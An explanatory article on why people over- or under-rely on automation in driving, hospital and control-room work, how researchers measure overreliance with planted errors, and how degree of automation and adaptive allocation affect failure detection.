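# Preventing harmful reliance on automation in safety-critical work: the measures, the evidence and the assurance

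## What harmful reliance is and why people stop checking

Automation is technology that selects data, interprets it, makes decisions or controls a process for a person. Partial driving automation steers a car and sets its speed, infusion pumps deliver drugs to hospital patients at a controlled rate, and automatic controllers regulate temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant. A person usually remains responsible, either supervising the automation, and so must step in when it fails, or making decisions with its advice. Harmful reliance occurs when that person stops checking and so misses a failure, or follows an error, that they could have caught.

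*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people do or do not rely on machines, describes how the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators in the review made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and lost the benefit of using them.

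### The terms

Reliance means acting on an automated system's output, or leaving a task to the system, without checking. The word does not imply blame, since everyone who uses a calculator relies on it.

| Term | Meaning | In a car | On a ward | In a control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on automation, or leaving a task to it, without checking | A driver lets cruise control keep the gap to the car ahead | A nurse runs the infusion rate that the pump has calculated | An operator leaves a tank's level to the controller |
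| Overreliance | Relying on automation where it is wrong or unable to cope and the person could have noticed | The driver leaves the steering to the car where roadworks have erased the lane markings | The nurse runs a rate ten times the usual one | The operator accepts a steady level reading although the tank has been filling for an hour |
| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring automation where it is right | The driver switches off emergency braking after two false alarms | A doctor dismisses a correct allergy warning | The night shift switches a sound controller to manual |
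| Automation bias | The tendency to put automated advice ahead of other available evidence | The driver follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign | The doctor accepts a computer's reading of a heart trace against the patient's symptoms | The operator acts on the software's diagnosis although two gauges contradict it |
| Complacency | Checking less often than the automation's reliability and the stakes warrant | After weeks without a fault, the driver seldom looks up | Staff stop comparing the monitor with the patient | The operator signs the hourly log unread |
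| Trust calibration | The match between a person's trust and the system's reliability in the situation at hand | The driver trusts lane-keeping on a dry motorway and takes over in snow | A pharmacist trusts the interaction checker for common drugs and looks up new ones | The operator trusts the controller in steady running and watches it during start-up |

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for what are listed in the table as overreliance and underreliance, and later authors still cite the paper for its vocabulary.

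Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, and a nurse may doubt a pump but rely on it because they are too busy to check it. Trust can also match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose a diagnostic aid gives the right answer for 95 per cent of adults and 60 per cent of children, and a doctor trusts it equally with both. The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows the particular function and moment.

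Calibrating trust requires someone to be able to establish whether an output was correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched the idea to decisions where the goals, options and consequences are unclear. They offer no experiment, but the limit seems real. Someone can check whether a dose is right or a car is in its lane, but the question of whether a frail patient should have an operation at all may have no correct answer against which to calibrate trust.

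Researchers disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are two things or one. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the words interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is still worth keeping, because complacency concerns how often a person looks, while automation bias concerns what the person does with conflicting evidence. A doctor who looks at all the evidence can still follow the computer's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

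A commission error is following wrong automated advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. By its account, the crew typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first match listed, a beacon at Bogotá, behind the aircraft; the aircraft began to turn and soon struck a mountainside. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when staff overlook a patient's visible decline because the monitor has not sounded an alarm.

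Prevention has to treat following wrong advice differently from missing a problem when the system gives no advice, because wrong advice at least gives a person an occasion to question it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the effects of wrong and missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct outputs. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey hold that automation bias can lead to both errors.

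### When relying is the sensible choice

Dzindolet and colleagues start from a rational decision-maker, who relies on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses than ignoring it. The same reasoning applies to a single check. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of checking, which includes whatever the person neglects meanwhile. The check is worth making when

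*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a pump gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, a half-minute check catches nine in ten of those errors, and the hospital measures losses in staff time. The check is then worth doing if an error would lose the hospital more than about 93 hours. The pump is equally reliable whatever it delivers, but the nurse should check it when a drug could put the patient in intensive care and can probably rely on it for a bag of plain fluid.

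Complacency here means skipping checks that would have been worth making. A single missed error does not show complacency, because even a sensible checker misses some errors. Researchers disagree about what evidence would show it.

Simply telling people to rely less on automation would replace one harm with another, because people sometimes reject automation that is more accurate than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. In some experiments, a contrast-detecting program gave its answer only after the student had answered. The students then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or the program's. Of those who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent still chose their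 own.

In another experiment, students saw the program's verdict first, and overreliance was more common than underreliance. The estimated probability that a student erred was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The pattern was the same whether the program was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the overreliance to the order of presentation. But a single choice about a reward is a different task from 200 separate judgements, and the slides that the program got wrong may also have been harder for people. It is safer to conclude that similar users with a similar aid can rely on it either too much or too little.

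False alarms are a common cause of underreliance at work, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose one reading in 1,000 indicates a real fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy readings. It will sound falsely about ten times for each real fault, so an operator who ignores it will usually be right.

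### Why checking falls away

Ward staff and drivers do not know *p*. They estimate it from what they have seen, and they can learn little from rare failures. If an aid is wrong once in 500 uses, a person who has used it 300 times has a 55 per cent chance of having met no error. If the aid is wrong once in 5,000 uses, that chance rises to 94 per cent. A person who has stopped checking also misses errors that do no immediate harm, so each uneventful use saves effort and seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary.

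PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the healthcare trade press, reports that people question automation less once they perceive it as reliable at least 70 per cent of the time. The article takes the figure from earlier work, and the figure makes a poor design limit in any case, because how much checking is warranted depends on the stakes.

People may barely change how they use automation, even after seeing a failure. Dzindolet and colleagues recount experiments by Lee and Moray in which volunteers ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems manually or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. The volunteers differed strongly in whether they preferred manual or automatic control, but they rarely switched between them within a session, even after a failure.

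Checking also takes effort, which people can avoid by accepting automated advice. In a flight-planning study cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, many pilots who received a poor route from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no route. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, report that undue trust becomes more likely as verifying that the automation is working becomes more complex. People may also defer to a computer as an expert, or feel less responsible because it shares the task. Mosier and Skitka proposed these two causes, and Dzindolet and colleagues include them in their framework.

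Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, according to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Bainbridge based this on vigilance studies, in which people watch a display for rare signals. She inferred that watching for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible, so people who supervise automation need alarms to detect them. That is a strong inference from tests with bare displays, since a road or a working plant offers more to look at. Bainbridge also saw that somebody must still notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep logs does not restore their attention, because people can copy figures without taking them in.

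Most people who supervise automation also have other work that draws their attention away. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. However, Romeo and Conti note that automation bias also appears when people have a single task, and that mental load predicts it better than the number of tasks does.

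People who seem prone to complacency may not be worse at catching automation failures. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. One condition of one experiment does not show that trusting people check better, but it is some evidence against screening staff by attitude.

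People who supervise automation for a long time get worse at checking it. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only watched the automation lacks that feel when an alarm sounds, and manual skill decays without use. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which re-examined Bainbridge's paper with case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

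### Distraction, fatigue and lack of skill

Inattention is a sign of reliance on automation if the person would have been watching without it. A driver who misses a braking lorry while texting is distracted because of reliance if they picked up the phone because the car was steering, but not if they would have texted in any car. Fatigue can also cause errors without reliance, since a tired nurse may misread a label with or without a smart pump. An operator who spots a fault at once but cannot stabilise the plant lacks skill, though years of leaving the plant to its controllers may be the reason.

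Real cases mix these causes, and investigators have to separate them, as in the 2024 crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation. The causes need different remedies, because a rest break won't help an alert operator who sees no reason to look, and a clearer display of the automation's limits won't keep a sleepy operator awake.

An error also doesn't count as overreliance if nobody in the person's position could have noticed it. A computer may decide faster, and on more variables, than any human can follow, and Bainbridge called checking such decisions in real time an impossible task. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, "abuse", for automation that designers and managers introduce without properly considering its effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine's.

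### Where one can intervene

The person at the controls is only one cause of harmful reliance, so preventive measures can also target the automation, the interface and the organisation. Designers can restrict the automation to conditions it can handle and make its failures easy to notice. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. The interface can make checking easier, for example by showing the target value beside the actual one, and can show users when the system is less reliable than usual. Measures aimed at the person include training, attention monitoring and requiring users to make their own judgement before they see the automation's advice. The organisation decides how much other work people must do while checking, and who is accountable for the checking.

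Regulators can make approval depend on evidence that people will catch the automation's errors. European law so far relies on human oversight, and Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who find that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act deals adequately with automation bias. The AI Act does require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard, since they concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

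## How to measure whether people rely too much

Watching a doctor accept a computer's advice does not show whether the doctor relied on it or had already reached the same view. An experiment can separate the two by having participants judge each case alone, then see advice that the experimenter has made wrong in some cases, and then give a final judgement. The experimenter counts how often participants switch to the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

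Among the cases that the person got right alone:

overreliance rate = cases where the person followed wrong advice ÷ cases where the advice was wrong.

Among the cases that the person got wrong alone:

underreliance rate = cases where the person rejected right advice ÷ cases where the advice was right.

Over all cases:

gain = accuracy of person and machine together − accuracy of the better of the two alone.

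Overreliance covers only automation errors that the person could have noticed, so the overreliance rate leaves out cases that the person got wrong without help. A correct answer without help is good evidence that the person could have noticed the automation's error, though some correct answers are lucky guesses. Someone who was wrong without help might also have caught the automation's error with a proper check.

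Suppose an aid advises a pharmacist on 200 prescriptions and is right about 160 of them.

| | Pharmacist right alone | Pharmacist wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (160) | 122, all still right at the end | 38, of which 19 end right and 19 wrong |
| Advice wrong (40) | 28, of which 21 end right and 7 wrong | 12, all still wrong at the end |

The overreliance rate is 7 ÷ 28, or 25 per cent, and the underreliance rate is 19 ÷ 38, or 50 per cent. The pharmacist alone was right 75 per cent of the time, the aid 80 per cent, and the two together 81 per cent, one percentage point better than the aid alone. A pharmacist who always chose correctly between their own answer and the aid's would have been right 94 per cent of the time.

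No single figure is enough to measure reliance. A pharmacist who ignored the aid would have an overreliance rate of zero, but an underreliance rate of 100 per cent and a gain of minus five points. Acceptance rates from a system in use are even weaker evidence, because they do not distinguish the 19 useful changes of mind from the 7 harmful ones.

The gain can be negative even when the aid seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the gain over the model alone was about minus 16 points. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or worded their questions poorly, but the trial did not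 test either explanation.

### Getting the unaided judgement

The simplest test records a person's judgement before and after they see the advice, in one sitting. However, committing to an answer first may make people resist bad advice, so this test can underestimate reliance in a workplace where the advice appears first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that tried both orders. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, and the investigators secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent) when it came first, and wrongly revised their own reading in 61 of 180 (33.9 per cent) when it came afterwards.

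The order made little difference there, though six radiologists are too few to be sure. The 33.9 per cent is also probably lower than the overreliance rate defined above. Six radiologists with 60 altered cases each make 360 readings, or 180 for each order, and the denominator seems to be all 180, including those the radiologists had got wrong at first. If they had been right at first in 150 of the 180, the overreliance rate would be 41 per cent.

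Holding the unaided and aided readings in separate sessions avoids the commitment problem. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The gap helps readers forget the images, but people also change their minds without advice. If readers reverse 10 per cent of their correct answers on a second unaided reading, part of an apparent overreliance rate of 25 per cent is noise. A second unaided reading by some participants would measure that noise, and having half the participants start with the AI would guard against practice effects.

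Another option is to compare groups. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians were randomly assigned to receive either unmodified suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Comparing the groups shows how the errors affected the physicians' reasoning overall, without requiring them to answer before seeing the suggestions. It cannot show which physicians would have been right without the suggestions, so it gives a difference in average scores but not an overreliance rate.

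Even an accurate measure of how people change their answers after seeing an AI's output does not show whether they checked it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised a reading after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A test should therefore record people's confidence and what they opened or looked at before answering.

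The harm from incorrect advice may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A tester needs that comparison to attribute an error to automation bias, but not to find out whether wrong advice leads to errors.

### Why asking people about trust is not enough

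Questionnaires are cheaper to run than tests with planted errors, but they measure trust, and how much people trust a system does not always match how much they rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines overreliance as behaviour rather than an attitude.

A single trust rating for a whole system also cannot show whether people trust it less when it is wrong. Two doctors may both rate their trust in an aid at six out of seven, even though one rejects its errors and the other accepts them all.

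Asking about each case is better, but people may not be able to make the distinctions the questions require. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public an AI's verdicts on 15 skin lesions. For each verdict, participants rated their trust, the verdict's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They hardly distinguished between the three, and their ratings did not get closer to the AI's actual performance as they saw more cases. The participants were lay people with no decision to make, so the study doesn't show what clinicians would do with the same verdicts.

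Studies conflict on whether people's attitudes predict how well they monitor automation. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high for complacency caught more failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a newer questionnaire, cites research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively. Questionnaires can help explain why someone followed wrong advice, but a low trust score is not evidence that a person would notice that advice is wrong.

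### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

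| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow it than more experienced ones. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. A test of reliance should count errors in each direction separately, because too high a category can lead to needless medical tests and too low a category to a missed cancer.

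The drop from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent compares mammograms that had right AI suggestions with others that had wrong ones. It is not a before-and-after comparison, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images would distort it. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no readings without the AI. The 60-point gap therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones, and nobody can calculate the overreliance rate exactly from it.

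The overreliance rate can only be estimated roughly, because nobody measured how accurate the radiologists were without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. That is an overreliance rate of about two-thirds, and it rises to three-quarters if they would have rated 79.7 per cent correctly alone. For very experienced radiologists, the rate is between 24 and 45 per cent if their unaided accuracy was between 60 and 82.3 per cent. The estimate for inexperienced radiologists is therefore fairly secure, but the estimate for very experienced ones depends heavily on the assumed unaided accuracy.

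Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40. A real system probably errs most often on ambiguous images, where the reader is also unsure, and planted errors may not follow that pattern. The error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, readers who see errors in nearly a third of cases may grow suspicious, and the experiment would then understate how much they would follow a better system.

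The harm done by the same behaviour also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly if 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and about 78 per cent if 3 per cent were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't estimate how many patients AI would harm in routine screening.

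Large trials can measure the net effect on patients. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. A net benefit doesn't rule out overreliance, so some radiologists in the trial may still have followed wrong advice.

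An eye-tracking study included an unaided baseline, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Sánchez reports that ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked less often and for less time at those cases. The study measured both omission errors and a change in attention, but it was small and used far more AI errors than readers would meet at work.

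### When someone is watching and has nothing to decide

To measure whether an operator relies too much on an automated controller, testers make the automation fail and record whether the operator notices, and how quickly. They use this method because an operator who is watching a controller doesn't form a separate judgement of each output that testers could record beforehand. The closest baseline for unaided performance is how well the same person detects faults while running the process by hand.

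Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked the automation less often than was optimal. Many researchers have taken a missed or late detection as proof in itself. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design may be at fault.

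Suppose a fault appears on a display for 10 seconds and then disappears, and the best rate for an operator to check the display, given their other duties, is once every 20 seconds. An operator who checks at that rate will miss half of these faults, while a complacent operator who checks every 40 seconds will miss three-quarters. The complacent operator is only one and a half times as likely to miss any given fault, so a single miss is weak evidence of complacency.

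To apply the objection, a tester needs to know how often the person should have looked. Take a fault that stays visible until someone notices it. Let *c* be the cost of a look, *f* the number of faults per second and *k* the cost of each second's delay. With a look every *T* seconds, looking costs *c* ÷ *T* per second. A fault waits *T* ÷ 2 seconds on average, so delay costs *f* × *k* × *T* ÷ 2 per second. The total is lowest when

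*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*f* × *k*)).

Suppose each second of delay in noticing a fault is twice as bad as the effort of one look. In a plant where a fault occurs once an hour, the operator should then look once a minute. In a plant where a fault occurs once in 100 hours, the best interval is ten minutes, which would be complacent in the first plant.

Information-sampling measures record what people look at. An eye tracker can log each glance at a gauge, and a simulator can hide each reading until the operator clicks on it. The tester compares how often the operator checked with the best rate of checking, and can find complacency even when no fault occurred. For a diagnostic aid, the tester can list the readings that would confirm or refute its advice and count how many the person opened before accepting it. A glance or a click does not prove that the person took in the value, so testers should still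 plant faults.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this approach to earlier data from a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated. It concluded that complacency does not explain the poor performance of participants whose automation had constant, high reliability. Their pattern of looking was less efficient than that of participants in other conditions, which suggested complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as uneventful running built up their trust.

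In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the formula above it depends on how often faults occur. The model and the formula assume different tasks and costs. An analyst who chooses the costs therefore also decides who counts as complacent, and should set them before seeing the data.

### How many planted errors a test needs

People who catch ten planted errors in a row may still miss many real ones. If they miss a share *p* of errors, the probability that they catch *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, a tester needs to plant enough errors to make that probability 5 per cent or less, and people have to catch them all. This requires 59 errors for a limit of 5 per cent and 299 for a limit of 1 per cent.

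| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed if people miss none | Planted errors needed if people miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester must choose the number of errors and of permitted misses before the test starts. A tester who instead keeps testing after each miss until the group catches 59 errors in a row will eventually pass almost any group. Even a group whose true miss rate is only 1 per cent has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one error in 59 and failing, so a tester who expects occasional misses should plan for the larger test.

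The calculation assumes that every planted error has the same chance of being missed and that the outcomes are independent. Testing one nurse repeatedly violates these assumptions if she becomes more watchful after the first error, and it doesn't measure how her colleagues perform. Spreading the errors across several nurses doesn't make the outcomes fully independent either, because a careless nurse tends to miss more than one.

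The usual correction divides the number of planted errors by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *r* is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If ten nurses face six errors each and *r* is 0.2, the 60 errors count as 30 independent ones. If the nurses catch them all, the test rules out a miss rate of about 10 per cent or more, rather than 5 per cent or more. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since catching 59 tenfold overdoses would not show whether nurses would notice a drug meant for another patient.

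### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Even a large and independent sample can overstate how well people catch the automation's errors, because errors are more common in the test than at work. As people encounter planted errors, they learn that the automation fails and that checking is worthwhile. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than when they ran the task by hand.

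When failures are rare, people also expect them less, which adds to the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of how supervisors lose track of automation, notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure. An operator who checks less often because faults are rare may be behaving optimally by the formula above, but will still be slower to find a fault when one occurs.

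Some evidence counts against a simple effect of how often a program errs. In the photograph experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, the program's accuracy did not change the pattern of overreliance. But even the most accurate program erred once in ten photographs, far more often than a hospital would accept from an infusion pump, so the experiments do not contradict the expectation that people miss more errors when errors are rare.

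Test sets also often make the target more common than it is in practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how high prevalence affects readers. Standard reading in the Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so cancer was roughly 100 times as common in the test set.

The most informative result is often how each person handles the first error after a long run of correct outputs, the situation Wickens and colleagues studied. A tester could give 59 people one planted error each, after 500 correct outputs. The errors would be nearly independent and the conditions closer to real work, but the test would take about 29,500 outputs, compared with a few hundred if every third output were wrong. Planting the errors during live duty would spread those outputs over ordinary shifts.

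## Deciding what to automate and where it may run

When a test shows that people miss too many of an automated system's errors, an employer can try to make them more watchful. A designer can act earlier, by automating less or by allowing the system to run only where it performs well. That choice determines what people have to check, and therefore how much displays, training and reminders can help.

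### Stages and levels

Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages, and a designer can automate any of them.

| Stage | In a car | On a ward | In a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A camera picks out lane lines and vehicles | A monitor highlights abnormal readings | Software brings up the gauges that have changed |
| Analysing it | The car warns that it is closing on the vehicle ahead | Software suggests a diagnosis | Software names the likely fault |
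| Choosing an action | The car proposes a lane change | Software recommends a drug and a dose | Software proposes which valve to shut |
| Acting | The car steers and brakes | A pump delivers the dose | A controller shuts the valve |

*What to Automate* (2013) distinguishes the type of automation (the stage it supports) from its level (how person and machine divide control). At different levels, software that helps choose a treatment might list several options, might pick one and proceed unless the doctor objects, or might proceed without asking. The degree of automation is higher when it covers later stages or works at a higher level within a stage.

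Degree of automation does not rank every pair of designs. Software that diagnoses fully automatically but leaves the treatment to the doctor has a high level of automation at an early stage, while software that only lists treatments has a low level at a later stage. No existing scale shows which of the two is more automated.

### What changes as automation does more

The lumberjack effect is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. It is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them tested the prediction using 18 experiments. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated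 Kendall's tau, a correlation between rank orders that runs from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result. Performance after a breakdown fell in five of the nine experiments. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Research on workload in cars is also divided. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found a poorer level of workload under partial automation than in manual driving, while others found about the same level.

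In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. That tests whether they can take over, not whether they notice that a system is still running but wrong. The meta-analysis counted commission and omission errors under awareness, where the correlation was weaker and results varied more between experiments.

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses for them. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and acting wherever they may have to take over. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran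 both.

A combat-flying experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when the computer did everything. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the pilots would have caught a misidentified target.

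The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The operators carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. They managed plant faults no worse with more automation, and their awareness seemed to improve.

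Wickens and colleagues reply that the software never failed. The fault was a valve that did not close, and software that helps operators manage such faults could well improve their response. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, and they measured awareness by asking operators which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. When asked directly, the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Statistical power was also a concern because each condition had eight crews. If each crew met one fault, a fall in detection from 90 to 70 per cent would add fewer than two misses on average.

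These objections show that the nuclear experiment did not refute the trade-off, but not that the trade-off occurs in real plants. According to the reply, that question is still open. Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned whether anyone can predict performance in a complex plant from such experiments. A plant manager therefore has good reason to expect a downside when automation takes over decisions, but has to measure how large it is with the plant's own system and staff.

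### When better automation causes more accidents

Suppose automation fails once in 1,000 hours and the people who watch it catch 90 per cent of the failures. If every missed failure causes an accident, there is one accident in 10,000 hours. The manufacturer then improves the automation so that it fails once in 2,000 hours. Because people now see fewer failures, they check less and catch only 70 per cent, and accidents increase to one in about 6,700 hours.

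| In 10,000 hours | Original automation | Improved automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 5 |
| Failures that people catch | 9 | 3.5 |
| Accidents | 1 | 1.5 |

The automation fails half as often and causes 50 per cent more accidents, because

accident rate = failure rate × share of failures that people miss.

Halving the failure rate makes the system safer only if the share of failures that people miss less than doubles, which here means that they must still catch more than 80 per cent. If the improved automation failed less than once in 10,000 hours, it would cause fewer accidents than the original even if people caught none of its failures. The danger lies between the original failure rate and this one, where the automation is reliable enough for people to stop checking it but still fails too often to run unchecked.

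Workplace records could show such a drop in detection even when people are checking as carefully as ever. Suppose people catch nine out of ten failures, and the improvement then removes five that everyone used to notice. People still catch four of the remaining five and miss one. Their detection rate has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent because the easy failures have gone, but the number of accidents has not changed.

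Planting the same failures in both versions would give better evidence. The tester would randomly assign operators to a version and have them work with it for months to learn how reliable it is, because an afternoon in a simulator is too short to learn the difference between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 2,000. Each operator would then face one planted failure, which would count as caught only if the operator noticed it and recovered in time. With about 62 people per version, the tester would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall in the share of failures caught from 90 to 70 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level.

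Answering the question from accident records takes far longer. To distinguish a rate of 1 accident per 10,000 hours from a rate of 1.5 with the same confidence, an investigator would need nearly 800,000 hours of operation with each version.

### Handing a task back for a while

*What to Automate* attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Adaptive allocation instead moves a task between person and machine during the work, depending on conditions or how the person is doing.

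In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether people monitor automation better after briefly taking over its task. In a flight simulation of three 30-minute sessions, volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation looked after the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly took them over. For comparison, other volunteers left the gauges to the automation throughout. All groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more.

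The period of manual control may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or it may have broken the monotony. The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards, and they met repeated failures in an hour and a half, so it cannot show how often an operator whose automation fails once a year would need to take manual control. Adaptive allocation is promising, but no one seems to have published a trial that periodically returned a task to working pilots, nurses or plant operators and then counted the automation failures they caught.

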